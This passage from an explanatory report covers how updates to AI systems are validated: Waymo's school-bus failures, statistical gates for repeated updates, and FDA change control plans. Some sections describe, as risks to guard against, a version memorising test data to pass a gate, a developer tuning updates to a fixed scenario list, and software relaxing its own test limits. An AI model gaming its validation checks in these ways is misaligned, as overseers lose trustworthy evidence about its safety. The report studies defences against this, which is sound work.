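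It isn't clear that Austin was unusual either. Waymo had driven 21.1 million driverless miles there by June 2026 and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Dividing the passes recorded by January by those miles gives about 1.1 per million in Austin and 1.0 in Atlanta. This comparison is rough because the passes and miles cover different periods and the two districts may record passes differently. Austin may have stood out mainly because every bus had cameras, since a district without them could have had the same problem without recording it.

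In December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours to try to reproduce the failure. According to School Transportation News, the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. Such a test is useful for recording lights and stop arms, but it can miss a rare failure. If software fails at one bus in 1,000, a test with 100 encounters has a 90% chance of finding nothing. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that could lead the software to calculate that it was blocking someone.

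### Other road users react

Waymo could run a new version of its software on recordings of every school bus its cars have encountered. But the other drivers' behaviour in these recordings depended on what the old version did, unlike the patients' outcomes in the Toronto replay.

Suppose a recorded Waymo car was travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The old version drove on. The new version brakes for a school bus at 5 metres per second squared:

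1. The Waymo car stops after 3 seconds and 22.5 metres.
2. The car behind has 42.5 metres in which to stop, the original gap plus those 22.5 metres.
3. In the recording it never brakes, so it covers 45 metres in the same 3 seconds. The replay counts a rear-end collision, and the safer version looks dangerous.
4. A real driver who reacted after 1 second and braked equally hard would cover 15 + 22.5 = 37.5 metres and stop 5 metres short.

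Replay can also make a bad version look safe. Another driver may have given way because the old version had edged into a junction. In the recording, that driver still gives way when the new version hangs back, so the new version gets a gap it wouldn't have had on a real street.

Importance weighting helps little here because a drive contains so many consecutive decisions. Engineers therefore replace the recorded traffic with simulated road users who react, but the result then depends on how those road users behave. In the example, the crash disappears only if the driver behind reacts within 1.33 seconds. The same new version of the Waymo software would therefore pass in a simulation where that driver reacts in 1 second and be hit in one where the driver takes 1.5 seconds.

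Simulated traffic needs its own validation. Testers can compare its reaction times, gaps between cars and rates of giving way with measurements from real streets. If drivers differ between cities, they would have to do this for each city. A stronger check is to predict how often an event will happen after a release and compare the prediction with the actual rate. Favarò and colleagues describe such a comparison during Waymo's rollouts, but without published figures outsiders can't judge how accurate the predictions are.

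A simulator can produce a precise crash rate that is wrong. *TeraSim* (2025) introduces a simulator with reacting traffic and reports that the planning module from Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed in it about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The paper treats this result as validating the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but it could equally mean that the simulated drivers were too reckless. To find out which is true, the researchers would need the crash rate of the same software in real traffic.

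The same question arises when a company simulates what a human would have done. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact, and that its model predicted an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. The comparison is fair about braking, but it presumably starts with the human at 17 mph too, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Blad reports that NHTSA's investigation covers, among other things, how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

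### Safety records across cities

Waymo's overall crash record is good. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo researchers of the first 7.1 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, did its own analysis, reported in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The latest figures come from Waymo.

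| Evidence | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result | Waymo's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early crash study | 7.1 million | Human crash rates, adjusted for road type and underreporting | 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 55% fewer reported to police | Its researchers wrote it |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million in four cities | Claims against human drivers | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury | Co-author |
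| Insurance Institute | About 50 million in four cities, 2021–2024 | 222 billion human miles in the same places and years | 68% fewer crashes of a kind reportable to police | None reported |
| Company figures | 271.3 million in five cities, to June 2026 | Average human rates where it operates | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries | Its own analysis |

The Institute's study is the most useful on transfer because it is independent and reports each city separately. Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, but more often in Austin. Waymo's service in Austin was new in 2024, so the Austin result probably rests on few miles and could be partly due to chance. It also predates the school-bus failures.

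A large pooled figure can't show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers in one city, so Austin needs a separate estimate with its own margin of error. Waymo drove only 7.8% of its miles there. Its pooled 82% reduction in injury crashes amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. If human crash rates were the same everywhere, about 80 of the expected crashes would have been in Austin. If Waymo had done no better than human drivers there, the other cities would have had 105 crashes instead of the expected 946, a reduction of 89%, and the pooled reduction would still be 82%.

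Crashes are also too rare for testers to judge each update in each city by its crash rate. At Waymo's pooled rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, testers would need roughly 36 million miles on each version for an 80% chance of detecting an update that doubled the rate. That is more than four times the distance Waymo had driven in Atlanta by June 2026. Crash data would not have revealed the school-bus problem either, because none of those passes caused a collision.

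### One driver for every city

Waymo argues for fleet-wide updates on the grounds that most driving skills carry over from city to city. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares the system's performance in each new city with a proven baseline, refines the software for local differences where necessary, and includes the refinements in its regular releases. It adds that there are fewer differences with every city. An update prompted by a rare hazard in Phoenix can then improve driving in Miami before anyone there meets that hazard. One version is also easier to test than a dozen, and the school-bus fix reached every affected car in 12 days.

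But cars that share a software version also share its faults. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Every car had the weakness, but the danger depends on how often a city floods. A version tested mostly in dry places could have a good record and still be unsuitable for a city that floods often.

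The Austin school district wanted local evidence before its students took further risk. In November 2025 it demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. A few days later, an NHTSA official emailed the company (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. The district told Community Impact that Waymo disagreed with its risk assessment and refused to stop.

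Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. That may be true. Human drivers in Austin now pass a little over 7,000 stopped buses a year, or about 3,500 in the five months in which Waymo cars passed 24. Waymo did better than average only if its cars made up more than about 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and the public figures don't include that share.

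No driver, human or otherwise, could guarantee perfect compliance, so the district's condition was probably too strict. Its request for restricted hours was more reasonable. Waymo's procedure lets the company limit miles by city and suspend part of the service, so it could have kept one version for the whole fleet and still kept the cars away from Austin's buses until the passes stopped. It would have lost eight hours of business a day in one city. To decide when to lift the restriction, both sides would have needed to know how many stopped buses Waymo cars met in Austin under each version, and how many they passed.

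## Statistical gates for an endless series of updates

Waymo's managers judge one release at a time. A system that updates itself could produce a new version every month, or every five hours as at Cursor, and no board could meet for each one. Statisticians have proposed using a gate instead, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from test results whether a new version may replace the current one. But a test that is reliable for a single update can become very unreliable over a long series.

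### Why separate tests fail over time

Suppose a test passes a bad version 5% of the time. If every proposed version is bad and testers use new data each time, the chance that at least one of G versions passes is 1 − 0.95^G. That is 51% after 14 updates and 64% after 20. Twenty updates would take under two years at one a month, or about four days at one every five hours.

In practice, some proposals are good. If only one in ten is bad, the chance of a mistake falls to 0.5% per update, and it takes 139 updates for the chance of at least one mistake to pass one half. A stricter test also delays a mistake without preventing it.

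Testers rarely have new data for every update, so they often reuse the same test set, which makes it more likely that an update with no real benefit will appear to help. Suppose an agent proposes eight changes that have no real effect on accuracy, and testers run them all on the same 2,000 cases. If each change alters whether the answer is right in 4% of cases, its measured gain varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points. The best of the eight will appear to gain about 0.64 points on average.

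Testers can correct for choosing the best of eight proposals, but this becomes harder when the agent builds new proposals on the winner. The winner scored highest partly because it suited these 2,000 cases, so later proposals increasingly fit the test set, which ordinary corrections don't account for.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads to useless updates. A language model tried to improve a program that classifies forest cover, proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. One gate always accepted the change with the largest measured gain on 2,000 reused test cases. Over 30 runs it accepted about 390 changes, and 75 of them (19%) brought no gain on 50,000 separate cases. With 10,000 test cases, the share was still 17%. The useless changes did little damage here, since the final programs were about 7 percentage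 points more accurate than the original. In a hospital, a useless change could be a greater burden, because staff have to adapt to it and testers have to check it.

### Small losses that add up

Bio-creep can occur even when every test result is correct. It comes from non-inferiority testing, which checks whether something new is at most slightly worse than what it replaces. Drug regulators accept such tests because a slightly less effective drug may have other advantages. But if testers compare each version only with the last one, the permitted losses add up. With a permitted loss, or margin, of 5 percentage points, ten updates that each lose 2 points would all correctly pass, and together they would lower a model's sensitivity from 80% to 60%.

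*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a series of updates to software that classifies patients. It defines an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than 5 points and at least one of them rises. In one simulation, each proposed update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates. Every two successive updates therefore lower both measures by 1.25 points.

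The policies differed mainly in which earlier version they used for comparison. The table gives sensitivity, and specificity followed a similar pattern:

| Policy | Steadily declining proposals (end of run) | Proposals that improve, then alternate (end of run) | Large improvements (average over run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| Accept every update | No better than chance | 71% | 79% |
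| Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% | 78% |
| Compare with the latest version | 72% | 80% | 77% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 78% | 80% | 75% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep, a gradual decline through a series of small, acceptable losses. Comparing with the first version prevented a long decline but let the system lose later gains, because a version well below the best one could still beat the original. If an update has to be acceptable against every approved predecessor, it can't fall more than one margin below the best of them, but the system improves more slowly when the proposals are good.

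The policy in the last row also limits how often it approves a bad version by chance. It allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this error budget, a little over 0.01 if the policy divides it evenly, and the policy recovers that part when the test leaves the window. With an infinite window, the policy would recover nothing, and its tests would become so strict that almost no update could pass. With a finite window, bad approvals can still accumulate, at up to about 1.3 expected per 100 rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic policy.

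### When the population changes

This error budget is reliable only if the patient population stays the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated changing populations, and the policy made few mistakes as long as the better of two versions stayed better. When the ranking kept changing, the policy approved some versions that were worse on average but happened to look better at the time. Sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for the locked first version. Updates can fail to transfer between seasons as well as between hospitals.

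Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, relaxed the assumption by letting patients change, even in response to the model, within a limit. No model's average loss (from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for the worst) may differ by more than a fixed amount between the current period and the recent past. The system may also decline to predict, for a fixed penalty that represents, for example, a clinician's time.

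The method runs several approval policies side by side, from never approving anything to approving everything, and combines them according to their weights. After each batch of patients, it multiplies every policy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ sets how fast the weights change. With λ = 1.6, two policies that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.4 have 62% and 38% of the weight after one batch. The system therefore approves updates less readily when new versions do badly and more readily when they do well.

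The method guarantees that average loss won't exceed the loss assigned to declining plus a margin. In the simulations the margin was 60% of that assigned loss, so if declining counted as 0.10, average loss could still reach 0.16. Feng also replayed ten years of intensive-care records from Boston, with a simulated developer who retrained a mortality model every quarter. The locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The method kept the average near 0.08, and approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075. Nobody could have known in advance that approving every update would be safe, which is a reason to use a method that adjusts as results come in.

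When a system is used across different hospitals, an average over all patients can hide failures at one of them. A hospital that supplied 5% of the patients could get bad predictions for ten years without changing the average much. Declining to predict wouldn't specifically protect its patients either, because the system declines at random rather than for the patients who are hardest to predict.

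### Continual validation

A gate could test every update strictly if fresh test data were very easy to obtain. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) simulate such data in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. Their method, continual validation, is for AI agents that analyse a study and reach a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a generic drug delivers the same dose as the original. It limits false positives, which are "yes" decisions when the right answer is "no". Testers can simulate as many studies as they like in which the right answer is "no" by construction.

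Even a routine update can change the false positive rate drastically. In one agent that Sun and colleagues cite, replacing the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the rate from 8% to 78%, when the target was 10%. Continual validation handles each proposed update as follows:

1. Testers freeze the new version, including its language model, prompts, tools, memory and thresholds.
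2. They fix a list of scenarios. Each one fully describes a situation in which "yes" would be wrong, for example a study of 36 volunteers, 10% of whom drop out, and a drug exactly at the limit of what regulators accept. If the new version uses a kind of information that no scenario varies, testers add scenarios that vary it.
3. Only then do they simulate new studies in every scenario.
4. They run the new version on these studies and calculate an upper confidence bound on its false positive rate in each scenario.
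5. They deploy the version only if every bound is at or below a limit, which is 4.52% for a target of 5%. Otherwise the current version stays in use.

The order of the steps matters because, if the developer could see the test studies first, a version could memorise them, give the answers a sound analysis would produce, and answer "yes" for every other study. It would pass despite a false positive rate of 100% on new studies.

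Testers also have to examine the whole version, because parts that are sound individually can cause errors when combined. In one example, two analyses each had a false positive rate near 5%, but an agent that tried the second whenever the first gave a negative result had a rate of 5.87%.

The main theorem guarantees that the gate has a probability of at most δ, the lifetime risk, of ever passing a version whose false positive rate exceeds the limit in any of its scenarios. This holds however many updates anyone proposes and however they choose them, even if they are trying to defeat the gate.

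The proof divides δ among the updates. Update number r gets the share

δᵣ = 6δ ÷ (π²r²)

and testers set the confidence level so that a bad version passes with a probability of at most δᵣ. The probability of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares of an endless series add up to exactly δ. For a lifetime risk of 0.005, they are:

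| Update | Share of the risk | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00304 | 0.00304 |
| 2 | 0.00076 | 0.00380 |
| 10 | 0.0000304 | 0.00471 |
| 100 | 0.000000304 | 0.00497 |

An update uses up its share even if it fails. Otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting bad versions until one got lucky.

Testers don't have to divide δᵣ again among the scenarios. To be accepted, a bad version must pass by chance in the scenario where it does worst, and the probability of that is at most δᵣ however many other scenarios there are.

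The 4.52% limit allows for the chance that the gate has failed, in which case the version in use might always return a positive result. The probability of a false positive in any one study is therefore at most 0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005, or 5%.

Unlike the 2019 policy, this gate never regains the error allowance it uses on each test. This is workable because stricter tests only require more simulated studies, and the number needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the update number. Testers can reduce that number by running a standard analysis with a known false positive rate on the same studies, since they then need to measure only where the new version's decisions differ from it. If the standard analysis has a false positive rate of 4% and the new version never returns a "yes" where that analysis returns a "no", testers need 1,414 studies per scenario for the first update and 4,050 for the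 thousandth. Without the comparison, the first update would need 28,008.

### Two experiments with a language model as developer

Sun and colleagues tested the gate on two analysts. One decides whether two drug products are equivalent, using studies in which healthy volunteers take both. The other decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature after a 14-day trial. In the second case, a false positive means launching a feature that doesn't increase the share of users who buy something.

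The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer. In each of ten rounds, it read a performance report and proposed one update, sometimes a new decision rule in code, and software decided whether to deploy the update. This is close to a self-update with an automatic gate, except that the analyst and its developer were separate. The researchers ran every gate 20 times. They reserved 0.001 of the lifetime risk for checking the standard analysis, which lowered the first update's share from 0.00304 to 0.00243.

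Without a gate, false positive rates reached 0.098 in the drug studies and 0.183 in the product trials. With continual validation, they never exceeded 0.045 and 0.044, respectively. Power is the probability of a correct "yes" when the products are equivalent or the feature works. The table also shows power, as a percentage of the power reached by a developer who deployed the best valid updates, but only where no run exceeded the 5% target.

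| Gate | Drug studies: runs that exceeded 5% | Product trials: runs that exceeded 5% | Power kept: drug studies | Power kept: product trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | – | – |
| Accept if power improves | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | – | – |
| Stored test set | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – | 98% |
| Options validated in advance | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 52% | 80% |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82% | 96% |

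Validating a list of options in advance was safe but couldn't accept new decision rules, which made up about a third of the drug analyst's updates. Continual validation could accept them, and the developer learned from the updates it rejected. In one product run, the developer proposed checking the results daily, which raised the false positive rate to 0.17. After the gate rejected this update, the developer wrote a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence, and the final version had a false positive rate of 0.043.

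The stored test set did slightly better than continual validation in the product trials. Its failures in the drug studies came from scenarios it didn't include, so they reflect missing scenarios more than overfitting. The developer had little opportunity to overfit with 500,000 stored studies per scenario and only ten rounds, so the experiments don't show how much fresh data matters over hundreds of updates. The evidence for a lifetime risk as low as 0.5% is the proof, because 20 runs without a failure can't confirm it. A gate that failed in one run out of ten would still have a 12% chance of getting through all 20.

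The amount of simulation also limits which agents can use the method. One update to the drug analyst could require 468 million simulated studies, with 500,000 in each of up to 936 scenarios. Running a language model on all of them would be impractical, so the researchers tested only the code that makes the final decision. This shortcut is valid if software restricts the language model to a fixed set of paths, each ending in a decision calculated by fixed code. Developers can then replace the language model without a new test. A diagnostic agent such as DxEvolve, whose written lessons affect its reasoning, would have to run in full on every simulated case.

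### Results in scenarios that nobody simulated

The guarantee covers only the scenarios on the list, so the researchers also checked the deployed versions in new ones. The drug analyst's false positive rate stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of 690 scenarios (96.5%), and its highest rate was 5.8%. The product analyst's rate never exceeded 4.4% in 116 scenarios.

The rate exceeded 5% in a few cases, all in scenarios where volunteers dropped out for a new reason, namely how strongly they had responded to the drug. Most of the new drug scenarios only changed the value of something the gate had already varied, such as the number of volunteers or the share who dropped out. Going from 36 volunteers to 42 is a mild test of transfer compared with moving to a hospital where patients drop out of the records for a different reason, and even a modest change in the reason for dropout caused some failures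 here.

A developer can also tune updates to pass a fixed list of scenarios. Sun and colleagues tried adding scenarios drawn at random after each freeze. The gate then rejected twelve updates that raised the false positive rate at numbers of volunteers missing from the original list. Four of these would have left the analysis unchanged in every original scenario, so the original gate couldn't have detected the problem. The random scenarios lowered the power kept from 82% to 79%, which seems a small loss.

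### Hospitals as scenarios

The guarantee covers a new hospital only if some scenario closely resembles it. The theory measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a hospital's data are at distance d from the nearest scenario, a version within the limit in that scenario could have a false positive rate of up to 4.52% plus d at the hospital, or 14.5% when d is 0.10. The formula is often useless for whole studies, because a study with 30 volunteers is at the maximum distance of 1 from every scenario with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers.

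A hospital may also differ in a factor that is the same in every scenario. Sun and colleagues describe a version whose false positive rate stays within the limit whenever two groups of volunteers have the same baseline, but approaches 100% as the baselines move apart. The hip-fracture model that relied on scanner details could fail in the same way if every simulated hospital used the same scanner.

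Developers could instead make each real hospital a scenario and replace the simulated studies with a silent run. The proof needs new cases from each scenario after the freeze. Real patients can supply them as long as the hospital's population stays the same, but they are much scarcer than simulated ones. Suppose an update must not newly miss more than 1% of sepsis patients at any hospital, and the silent run finds no newly missed patient. To meet the first update's share of 0.00304, each hospital needs 577 sepsis cases, because 0.99^577 is just below 0.00304. The tenth update needs 1,035 cases per hospital, while an ordinary test at 95% confidence would need 299.

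Twenty hospitals would together need 11,540 cases for the first update and 20,700 for the tenth. Because each hospital has to pass separately, extra cases at one couldn't make up for a shortage at another. Even treated as one site, the two small rural hospitals in Mass General Brigham's silent run would need more than two and a half years to reach the 577 cases each site needs for the first update.

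More sites also make it harder for a good update to pass. If it has a 90% chance of passing at each hospital, its chance of passing at all ten independent hospitals is only 35%. Larger samples can restore the odds. In the researchers' calculation, a version with a 4% false positive rate needs 28,008 simulated studies to have a 90% chance of passing in one scenario. To have the same chance with 580 scenarios, it needs 64,845 in each, or 37.6 million in total.

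Random sampling could extend a guarantee to hospitals that nobody tested. By the formula for random scenarios, if an update passes at 58 hospitals drawn at random after the freeze, testers can be confident that it exceeds the limit at no more than 10% of the hospitals in the pool they sampled. The tenth update would need to pass at 105 hospitals. The sepsis study behind the earlier prediction interval included only four hospital systems, none chosen at random.

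The guarantee limits false positives but not missed cases, so a version that always returned a negative result would pass at every hospital. Testers can also require that power not fall, which does not weaken the theorem, but they need enough real or simulated positive cases at each site to check power.

### Gates that certify average improvement

Other gates for self-improving agents test whether a change raises the average score. In the forest cover experiment, the researchers proposed one called REUSE, which lets testers keep a single test set for the whole search. The developer sees only which change was accepted, if any, and never the scores, so later proposals can depend on the test set only through those decisions.

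REUSE prepares for every list that could have occurred. If it has accepted p changes before round t, with K candidates per round, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible lists, where C counts the ways to choose the p rounds. Each comparison gets this share of the overall error level α:

share = α ÷ [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

In round 10, after two accepted changes and with eight candidates, there are 2,304 possible lists and 18,432 possible comparisons. Each comparison's share of a 5% α is about two in a billion. If there are 200 test cases where one version succeeds and the other fails, the new version would have to succeed on about 142 of them, compared with 113 in an ordinary test at the 5% level.

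With 2,000 test cases, the gates compared as follows over 30 runs:

| Gate | Changes accepted | Accepted with no real gain | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the largest measured gain | About 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Test each change at 5% | About 192 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Split 5% evenly over 1,600 comparisons | About 39 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | About 96 | 0 | 7.02 points |

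REUSE did very well, but its formula explains only part of its lead over the even split. With eight candidates, it is more lenient than the even split only in the first nine rounds, and only until it accepts a change. The rest presumably comes from which candidates reached the test. For instance, the method allows developers to select one candidate on separate data first, which makes the test less strict.

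*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a gate for coding agents. The agent may change only the software around a fixed language model and a small add-on to the model. Each change draws on a fixed error budget and must pass a test that remains valid however often someone looks at the results. Of 52 programming tasks, the system solved 28 instead of 24 with one strong language model and 34 instead of 29 with another. Sengupta found that the choice of language model mattered more than the added mechanisms.

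A certificate of average improvement can be correct even when the update causes harm. In the product trials, a gate that required only higher power let the false positive rate reach 0.817, because an analyst that approves more features finds more that work but also launches more that don't. A score that penalised false launches would have reduced this problem, so the score was partly at fault. Sun and colleagues name safety and cost as other measures that a future version of REUSE could control.

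Changing the score wouldn't make the guarantee transfer to other sites, because these gates certify the average score for the population that supplied the test cases. If an update helps the larger group at one site and harms the smaller one, REUSE could certify it with near certainty, but the update could lower average accuracy at a site where the proportions are reversed.

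## Rules that approve updates in advance

A statistical gate can show that an update is good enough to install, but a medical device maker also needs legal permission to install it. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that retrains its software every few months would find it impractical to wait for a review each time.

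FDA can authorise updates to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device, listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If FDA authorises both, the maker can make those changes without applying again. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress put it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exemption.

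In both systems, regulators approve a procedure for producing future versions. Whether this protects patients at a particular hospital depends on which tests the plan requires there.

### What a US plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often the maker expects to make it. FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.
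2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes the results a new version must achieve.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The third part addresses failures like OpenAI's flattering update, in which changes that looked good separately did harm together. But the maker writes this part before any of the new versions exist, so the maker can only anticipate such combinations. FDA therefore also recommends testing the whole device after each change.

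The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is, and a maker that departs from it can face seizure of its devices or a court injunction. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the reissued version has the same three parts and the same coverage of automatic and local updates.

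### Automatic updates and updates for one site

In FDA's terms, an update is automatic if software installs it without any human decision, and manual if a person has to review or approve it. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that makers limit how far the software may change itself. The review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

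A plan must also state whether each change will reach every device or only some. If a change applies to a single hospital, the maker should describe the local conditions that justify it. Updates can range from continuous to once a year or less.

FDA expects makers to consider patients' race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, and the places where staff will use the device. It asks how the maker will notice if performance changes in a particular group. But it sets no general limit on how much performance may fall in one group when the average improves. The maker proposes a limit and FDA judges it case by case.

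Test data should represent the intended patients and should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. This is a sensible test of transfer for an update that goes to every hospital, but it would test a model fitted to one hospital at sites where nobody will use it. Its maker would have to argue for testing on later patients at the same hospital instead.

The agency also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. This prevents repeated updates from gradually making the device worse than the original, but bio-creep could still erase improvements made since then unless the maker also compares each new version with the best one so far.

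### Version labels and failed tests

FDA recommends that the labelling describe the version a user has, including any changes made for that site. It also asks makers how users will see the version when they look at a result, and whether users can refuse an update. A new version generally needs a new unique device identifier, the code on the label that identifies the device.

To trace a harmful update, investigators would also need every output to be stored with the system's version number. Without it, a hospital that noticed missed cases in March couldn't tell which of them came from the version installed in February.

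When a new version fails its test, the plan should commit the maker to recording the failure and not installing the version. If the maker investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, it may repeat the test. In *Small Change*, an analysis of the guidance, regulatory expert Baumhardt (2025) takes this to mean that only a failure the maker can't resolve blocks an update.

The exception is reasonable if, say, someone loaded a corrupted file, but dangerous if makers use it to explain away poor results. A bad version that has a 5% chance of passing one test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. A plan could reduce this risk by listing acceptable reasons for a repeat and requiring new test patients each time. FDA asks how makers will avoid overfitting to a test set they reuse, but it doesn't set an error budget for a series of updates.

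### A plan for a device that refits itself

Consider software that warns nurses when adult patients on a ward are deteriorating. Its maker wants each hospital's copy to refit itself every six months. The plan might work like this:

1. The software takes the hospital's records from the past year, sets aside the latest three months for testing and refits the model on the rest.
2. It chooses a new alert threshold within a range fixed in the plan.
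3. It runs the new, current and original versions on the test patients.
4. It installs the new version only if the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity lies entirely above 75%, false alarms haven't risen beyond a set limit, and no listed patient group has lost more than an agreed amount.
5. If the version fails, the software records the result and keeps the current version.
6. After an update, the previous version runs silently for three months, ready for a rollback.

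In a similar hypothetical example from FDA, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, to improve its performance at particular sites for patients with a certain condition. The maker checks the new settings against patient outcomes, installs the update only at those sites and explains the local changes in the labelling. The maker doesn't need to submit a new application. But because the maker does the retraining, the example doesn't settle how FDA would treat software that refits itself.

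The table applies the guidance to possible changes in the ward software. FDA would still have to judge the actual plan.

| Change | Could the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Refit on the same kinds of data from the hospital's adult ward patients | Yes, with limits and tests for automatic local updates |
| Move the threshold within the agreed range | Yes, if the tests cover model and threshold together |
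| Accept readings from another brand of monitor | Yes, if the plan sets minimum specifications for monitors |
| Improve predictions for dialysis patients, who are already in the approved population | Yes, if the plan names this change and its tests |
| Add nurses' written notes as an input | Perhaps, if FDA accepts it as a limited, specific change; otherwise a new application |
| Judge the refit by a different definition of deterioration | New application, because the maker would no longer be following the protocol |
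| Use the software for children | New application, because they are outside the intended population |
| Predict deterioration a day ahead instead of detecting it | New application for the new claim |
| Let the software relax its own test limits | New application in most cases, because this changes the plan |

The last row matters most for systems that improve themselves. Software may change the model under an authorised plan, but a system that could also rewrite its tests would be approving its own updates.

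Even under a good plan, small hospitals would have trouble approving updates because they have few test cases. Suppose the new version catches 82% of cases at a large hospital with 400 test cases. The confidence interval starts at about 78%, which is high enough to pass. At a small hospital, the version does slightly better, catching 33 of 40 cases, but the interval starts at about 68%. The version fails, and the small hospital keeps its current one, which might be getting worse.

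When a plan covers many sites, a test that catches most bad versions will still let some through. If 200 hospitals each refit the model twice a year, the plan produces 400 versions a year. If one in ten is bad and the test passes 5% of bad versions, about two bad versions a year will go into use without FDA reviewing them, although it will have reviewed the test.

Refitting on the hospital's own records could also lead the software to underestimate the risk for patients who did well because its alerts led to treatment. FDA asks makers how they will limit bias in new training data, but its guidance doesn't specifically mention this feedback loop. A careful plan would include a way to estimate what would happen to patients without an alert, which the silent run in step 6 wouldn't provide.

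### How many devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied AI devices that FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Only 72% of the plans had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users.

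In radiology alone, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 AI devices with plans in data up to April 2026. FDA had cleared 22 of them in 2025. FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine of the 34, so a count based on only one source may be wrong.

Retraining on new data was among the most common planned changes to radiology devices. The public summaries, however, described no drift-based triggers for retraining and no continuous performance monitoring. The makers may have given FDA these details confidentially, but a hospital reading the summary couldn't tell what would cause its device to be retrained or how anyone would know whether retraining had helped.

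Both counts include authorised plans that makers may not have used. At least one maker has used its plan. The maker of Fibresolve, the lung-disease software, retrained it under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity and perform no worse than its predecessor in subgroups, within a set margin. This was a single update made by people, so it shows that makers can retrain software under a plan but provides little evidence about automatic updates.

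Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One barrier may be the work involved. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a plan takes substantial effort before authorisation and may not speed up later changes. It also warns that FDA's reliance on private discussions with each maker could lead to inconsistent advice and deter some companies. Other companies may not expect to make changes that would need a new application.

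### US policy in 2026

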